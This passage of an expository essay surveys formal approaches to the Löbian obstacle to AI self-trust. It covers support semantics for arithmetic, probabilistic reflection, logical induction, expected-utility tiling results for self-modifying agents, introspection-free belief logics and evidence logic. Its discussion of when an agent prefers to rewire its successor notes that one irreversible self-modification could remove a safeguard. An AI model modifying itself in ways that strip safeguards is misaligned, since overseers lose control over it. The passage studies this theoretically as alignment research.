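*On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (Gheorghiu, 2026) shows that a theory can support its own consistency statement without proving it. Tor Sandqvist introduced this support relation to explain the meaning of logical words through inference, without assuming a world of mathematical objects.

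The definition starts with a base, a set of rules for inferring simple sentences from other simple sentences. In arithmetic, the simple sentences are equations without variables. A base supports a simple sentence if the sentence can be derived with the base's rules. The contradiction ⊥ is not a simple sentence. A base supports ⊥ if it supports every simple sentence, and is consistent otherwise. It supports "for every x, φ(x)" if it supports φ(t) for every term t without variables, such as SS0 + S0. It supports φ → ψ if every larger base that supports φ also supports ψ. A theory supports φ if every base that supports the theory's axioms supports φ.

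In the usual language of arithmetic, every term without variables denotes a standard number, and nothing in the definition corresponds to a nonstandard one. So if a consistent base supports "some number codes a proof of φ in T", it must support this for a particular standard number, which codes an actual proof. Gheorghiu shows that the base supports each line of this proof, and therefore φ. So every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic supports □T φ → φ for every φ, and hence Con(T).

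This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because a theory may support sentences that it does not prove. PA supports exactly the sentences that are true of the standard numbers, because a consistent base that supports PA's axioms supports exactly the true equations, and its quantifiers range only over terms for standard numbers. No program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic, so an agent cannot in general find out what PA supports by searching for proofs. If the language has an unlimited supply of unused constants, support and provability coincide, so PA no longer supports Con(PA).

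Gheorghiu (2026), in *Classical Arithmetic Without Bivalence*, also proves that PA is consistent by describing a base that supports its axioms. Both sides of every equation that this base supports have the same value, so the base does not support 1 = 0 and is therefore consistent. The only induction in the proof is ordinary induction on numbers, but the proof also uses the definition of support, which PA cannot express. Gheorghiu does not claim that these methods are more secure than PA.

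We can't tell which of a theory's theorems to believe from the fact that it supports its own consistency statement. Gheorghiu's result applies to A, so A supports "if A proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". A also proves that A proves 0 = 1, and every theory supports what it proves. A therefore supports 0 = 1, as well as both Con(A) and its negation. Anna's reason for accepting the Π1 theorems of A is still that no ordinary proof in A ends in a contradiction.

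## Self-trust through probability and through weaker kinds of belief

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3 for provability, so the theorem applies to another notion of belief only if that notion satisfies similar conditions. Someone who thinks that her beliefs are usually right, without being certain of it, may therefore be able to trust herself in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for PA.

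### How confident a consistent reasoner can be

Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. He imagines an AI that could save energy by replacing its deduction engine with one that evaluates statements pseudo-randomly, and asks what reason it has to keep the original. One commenter thought the AI only has to deduce that random evaluation would give worse results. Christiano replied with an example in which the AI must choose between two boxes, and the engine reports that box A holds a nickel and that opening box B is fatal. To deduce that the engine is useful, the AI would have to prove "if the engine proves that A is the better choice, then it is". By Löb's theorem, the engine would then prove that A is better, whatever the boxes held.

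Suppose instead that the AI gives statements probabilities. Let P(X) be the probability it gives X now, and P_t(X) the probability it will give X at a later time t. Christiano counts the AI as believing itself well calibrated about a statement S at time t if P(P_t(S) = p and S is true) = p × P(P_t(S) = p) for every p. When p is 1, the AI is certain that if it gives S probability 1 at time t, S is true. Christiano thought that Löb's argument would then make it certain of S. He asked whether the AI could consistently believe something weaker, with any number from p − 0.01 to p + 0.01 allowed in place of p.

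An AI that records probabilities to a fixed number of decimal places cannot meet Christiano's condition for self-trust if it knows exactly which probabilities it assigns. Let W be equivalent to "at time t the AI will give W a probability below 0.5". For each p, Christiano compares the probability that W is true and the AI gives it probability p with the probability that the AI gives it probability p. If p is below 0.5, giving W probability p makes W true, so the two are equal. But the first should be less than 0.51 times the second, so both are 0. If p is 0.5 or more, giving W probability p makes W false, so the first is 0. The first should also be at least 0.49 times the second, so the second is 0 too. The AI would therefore give probability 0 to every probability it might assign to W, although it knows that it will assign one of them. To avoid this, it has to be slightly unsure which probability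 it assigns.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a reflection principle that allows for this. Yudkowsky announced it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to φ. The reasoner's own language also has a symbol for P, and P('φ') is the expression in that language for the probability of φ. The principle states that for all numbers a and b,

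if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between two limits, the reasoner is certain that it does. It follows that if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with a sentence W that is equivalent to P('W') < 0.3. If P(W) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and hence certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that W was false, so P(W) would be 0. Therefore P(W) is exactly 0.3.

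The reasoner never learns this exact value, because the principle covers only open intervals around 0.3. It is certain that P('W') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every narrower open interval around 0.3. But it gives a 30 percent probability to P('W') being slightly below 0.3, and 70 percent to its being 0.3 or slightly above. The difference it is unsure about is smaller than every positive fraction, much as a nonstandard number is greater than every standard one.

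To test the principle against Löb's theorem, we count the reasoner as believing φ when P(φ) = 1. For every φ, the reasoner is certain of the conditional "if P('φ') = 1, then φ". If P(φ) = 1, it is certain of φ, and so of the conditional. If P(φ) < 1, it is certain that P('φ') is below some number less than 1, and so that the "if" part is false. So the reasoner satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every sentence, but it does not believe every sentence.

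Condition D1 fails. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to P('λ') < 1. If P(λ) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and hence of λ, so P(λ) must be 1. But being certain of λ means being certain that P('λ') is less than 1. The reasoner therefore lacks exact knowledge of its own beliefs, since it assigns λ probability 1 while being certain that it assigns λ slightly less than 1.

The proof that such a P exists maps each assignment P₀ that obeys the laws of probability and gives the theory's axioms probability 1 to a set of assignments. These are the assignments that give probability 1 to everything the principle requires about P₀. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields an assignment that belongs to its own set. One commenter noticed that the draft stated the existence theorem only for sentences that do not contain the symbol P. That version would be trivial, because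 an assignment that uses only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof covered all sentences, and the authors corrected the statement.

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for computing P. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone found a computable version and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The principle also leaves open what an agent should expect from actions it is certain not to take. Another commenter's example uses a sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5, so A seems to be worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. Its probability for choosing A is then 0, and the principle does not restrict its probability for G given that it chooses A. If that probability is over 0.5, A looks worse than B, and the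 agent chooses B as it expected to.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives a computable method of assigning probabilities to sentences and revising them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n, between 0 and 1 dollar, of a share that pays one dollar if φ is true. A slower process lists theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

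A trader is a program that each day takes the prices so far and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its running time on day n can grow only polynomially with n. We calculate its net worth under every assignment of truth values to sentences that is compatible with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "not", "and" and "or". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such assignments, has no upper limit but never falls below some fixed amount. Suppose 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is on the list, the trader gains 50 cents every day.

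A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind exploits. Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that every theory whose axioms a machine can recognise has a computable logical inductor.

Self-referential sentences could make this impossible. Let χ be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price would profit whatever the price was. The definition excludes this trader by requiring that the amounts a trader buys and sells vary continuously with the prices. A trader that meets this requirement and buys at one price but sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

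### Consistency up to a given proof length

A logical inductor can assign high probability to theorems long before they appear on the list. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and repeat without limit.

This gives the inductor a form of belief in consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and for each n consider the sentence "no PA proof of at most f(n) characters ends in 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by a finite check. The sentences are quick to write down because each contains a definition of f and not the value f(n). So for large enough n, an inductor that learns from the theorems of PA is almost certain on day n that PA has no proof of a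 contradiction of up to f(n) characters, even though the check could take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem doesn't give a day by which the inductor's probability will be close to 1.

Anna's theory A shows how little this belief implies about the theory's other theorems. Like PA, A proves each sentence of this kind about itself, so an inductor that learns from A gives a probability tending to 1 that A has no contradiction of up to f(n) characters. But A also proves its own inconsistency, so the inductor's probability that A has a contradiction of some length also tends to 1.

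### The limiting probability of Con(PA)

The price of every sentence converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, for instance, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limit is 1 for a theorem and 0 for a sentence the theory refutes. For a sentence the theory leaves open, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, and *Logical Induction* reports that how far it is from 0 and 1 depends on the sentence's complexity.

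If PA is Σ1-sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA). The inductor's limiting probability for Con(PA) is therefore less than 1, although the probability it assigns to PA's consistency for proofs of length up to f(n) approaches 1 as n grows. The definition of a logical inductor does not determine the limiting probability for Con(PA) or guarantee that it is high.

Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner's probability for a Π1 sentence should approach 1 as more and more of its instances are confirmed. A logical inductor does not meet this requirement. *Logical Induction* cites a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approximate probabilities that meet the requirement while also satisfying a weak form of coherence and never becoming certain of sentences that the theory leaves open.

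Only theorems have limiting probability 1, so Löb's theorem still applies to certainty in the limit. An inductor over PA assigns limiting probability 1 to "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture.

An inductor over PA can still use a theory it does not accept. If ZFC proves a Π1 sentence φ, the inductor's limiting probability for φ is at least its limiting probability for Con(ZFC). The same bound holds for credences in the certification procedure. Someone who assumes Con(ZFC) can assert φ, but a limiting probability of 0.7 for Con(ZFC) guarantees only that the limiting probability for φ is at least 0.7.

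The inductor can also adopt such an assumption by conditioning on it. Its probabilities given Con(PA) form a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA), and this new inductor assigns probability 1 to Con(PA). But if PA is sound, the new inductor's limiting probability for the consistency of PA + Con(PA) is again less than 1. Repeating the step leads to the same sequence of theories that a reasoner gets by adding consistency statements one at a time.

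### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor also trusts its future probabilities. In a talk on the algorithm, Critch (2016) described it as assigning a high probability to the accuracy of its own predictions. The theorem compares the inductor's beliefs on day n with those on a later day f(n), again for a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can quickly write down. Roughly, if on day n the inductor conditions on its day-f(n) probability for φₙ being above p, it assigns φₙ a probability of at least p, up to an error that tends to 0 as n grows.

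The supposition must have a soft edge, so that a later price just above p gets little weight. Otherwise the theorem would fail for a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is certainly false, but the theorem would require it to be at least 50 percent likely. The inductor expects the later price to be very close to 50 cents. With a soft edge, such prices get almost no weight when p is 0.5, so the sentence is no longer a counterexample.

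If the reservoir program were a logical inductor, it could use this trust to judge a later version of itself. It would give an action a probability of at least about 0.99 of keeping the dam safe, conditional on its later self giving that action a probability above 0.99. It could do this without identifying the action in advance.

D2 fails for belief in this sense. If believing a sentence means giving it a probability above 0.99, the program may believe φ and "if φ, then ψ" while giving ψ a probability only slightly above 0.98. The proof of Löb's theorem uses D2 several times, so it fails here. But for the same reason, the program gets no guarantee that covers all of its later decisions together. If each of 100 decisions has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a flood, the chance that none does is about 37 percent.

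### Expected utility and self-modification

The parent program in the 2013 tiling model needed a proof that its successor's actions would reach the goal. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent would keep its design. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility.

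Suppose the reservoir program sets the gates in the morning and again in the evening. In the morning it can also rewire itself to choose a particular setting in the evening. On Demski and colleagues' definition, the morning program trusts the evening program if it does not prefer to rewire it.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response to its current observation that it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it calculates expected utility from its original probabilities. One version of UDT chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. Every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so if utility depends only on behaviour, the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modifying policy. But this involves little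 trust, because the morning program has already made the evening program's decision.

The main theorem is about an earlier version of UDT, which makes each choice separately. In terms of the reservoir, it assumes the following:

- Each modification changes only one other choice and does not force further modifications.
- Rewiring the evening choice has the same expected utility as pretending to rewire it, given that the evening program makes the same choice anyway.
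- If the evening program makes its part of the best combination of a morning and an evening choice, the morning program expects to do at least as well as with any particular combination.
- The morning program is certain that the evening choice that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination.
- The morning program is certain that the evening program will follow the rules of UDT.

Under these assumptions, the program never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second assumption implies that rewiring is worth the same as a particular combination of choices, so it is worth at most as much as the best combination. The third implies that the morning program can expect at least this much if the evening program makes its part of the best combination, and the last two make it certain that it will. Some ordinary morning action is therefore at least as good as rewiring.

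The assumption about coordination can fail. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it presses red. Such an agent could gain from a modification that made it press green.

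The third assumption is the most demanding one about the successor. The morning program does not have to predict which setting the evening program will choose, but it must not underestimate how good that setting will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. They think the assumption almost violates their own requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

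Löb's theorem does not block this argument because the morning program never infers that a sentence is true from its successor's proof of it. The assumption about the successor's value replaces the reflection principle. It is a condition on the agent's expectations, and the agent doesn't have to prove it. But the agent no longer has a proof that its actions reach the goal. If the program is wrong about the reservoir, the theorem gives it no reason to prefer a more accurate successor.

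Since the agent has expectations about its own expectations, it also has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 reflection principle for this, but note that it is not computationally feasible. Logical induction is computable, but its early prices can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for UDT, which evaluates every action using the agent's original probabilities.

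*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned later document, weakens the third assumption. If the morning program underestimates the value of its successor's choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The document then argues that if an agent learns over many rounds, its average preference for self-modification tends to 0. One version of the argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other. In another version, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary choices infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

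Even with an average that tends to 0, the agent could strongly prefer to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single irreversible change could remove a safeguard. The document also assumes that the agent and its successor use the same set of prices. Its argument would have to change for a successor with its own probabilities, like the faster program that the reservoir program planned to build.

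### A logic without positive introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, avoids Löb's theorem without using degrees of belief. Let Bφ mean that an agent believes φ. In the standard logic of belief, the agent believes every theorem of the logic, believes what follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, and never believes a contradiction. It also satisfies positive introspection,

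Bφ → BBφ,

which means that it believes that it believes whatever it believes.

These axioms give counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. If the language also contains self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for B. The agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, since this is a theorem of the logic. By the same argument as in Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent then believes a contradiction, so the logic is inconsistent.

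Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, the counterpart of D3. One of the two proposed logics replaces it with a weaker condition, that the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A small model shows that Löb's theorem no longer follows from the axioms. In situation w, the agent thinks it is in situation v. In v, where a sentence p is false, it also thinks it is in v. In v the agent does not believe p, so the conditional "if the agent believes p, then p" is true there. So in w the agent believes this conditional but does not believe p.

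The agent in this logic may believe that opening a gate is safe without believing that it believes this. It may then be unable to predict that it will open the gate, which makes planning harder. A program whose beliefs are the theorems of PA cannot avoid Löb's theorem in this way, because PA proves D3 for its own provability predicate.

Even without positive introspection, the logic is inconsistent if it allows self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents must allow them. The contradiction comes from the logic's operator for knowledge, which has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let S be equivalent to "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, and so the agent would not know S. This proves that the agent does not know S, which is equivalent to S. So S is a theorem,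 and by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. To keep such sentences, one would have to weaken the axiom or the rule for knowledge as well. The same argument does not work for belief, since a belief can be false.

### Kosoy's evidence logic

Vanessa Kosoy proposed in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* that a program should weigh proofs as evidence. One aim is to let an AI accept a theorem another agent has proved in the same formal system, as Weaver's machine needed to do with its assistant's reports.

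In evidence logic, each sentence s has an interval of probabilities from Pmin(s) to Pmax(s). To find it, we calculate a penalty for each possible probability q. Each n-bit proof of s adds 2⁻ⁿ(1 − q)² to the penalty, and each n-bit proof of "not s" adds 2⁻ⁿq², so short proofs count for more than long ones. The interval consists of the values of q with the smallest total penalty.

This works even if the theory is inconsistent. Suppose the only evidence about s is a 10-bit proof of s and a 12-bit proof of "not s". The first has four times the weight of the second, and the total penalty is smallest when q is 0.8.

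Evidence about probabilities also counts, so a proof that Pmin(s) is at least 0.9 penalizes values of q below 0.9 but not higher ones. This gives the program a graded version of the step from "s is provable" to s. It does not need the conditional □s → s as a theorem, so the hypothesis of Löb's theorem is not met.

One commenter objected that strong evidence for the existence of strong evidence is not always strong evidence. Kosoy answered that the strengths are multiplied at each level. For example, suppose there is a proof that the statement "Pmin(s) is at least 0.9" has a probability of at least 0.9. This proof counts for s with only 0.9 times the weight of a direct proof of the statement. But the lower weight matters only if there is also evidence against s. If this proof is the only evidence about s, the penalty is still 0 for every q from 0.9 to 1, so Pmin(s) is still 0.9. The same is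 true for any number of levels.

Another commenter suspected that Löb's theorem would cause trouble again if the theory proved that Pmin(s) is at least 1, since such a proof counts for s as much as a direct proof of the same length. Kosoy replied that the usual notion of consistency does not apply to this system, because it assigns probabilities even when the theory is inconsistent, so a contradiction does not make the program accept every sentence. But the program also loses the guarantee that Anna gets from consistency, which is that every Π1 theorem of the theory is true. It can give a false Π1 sentence a high probability because the proofs for the sentence are shorter than the proofs against it.
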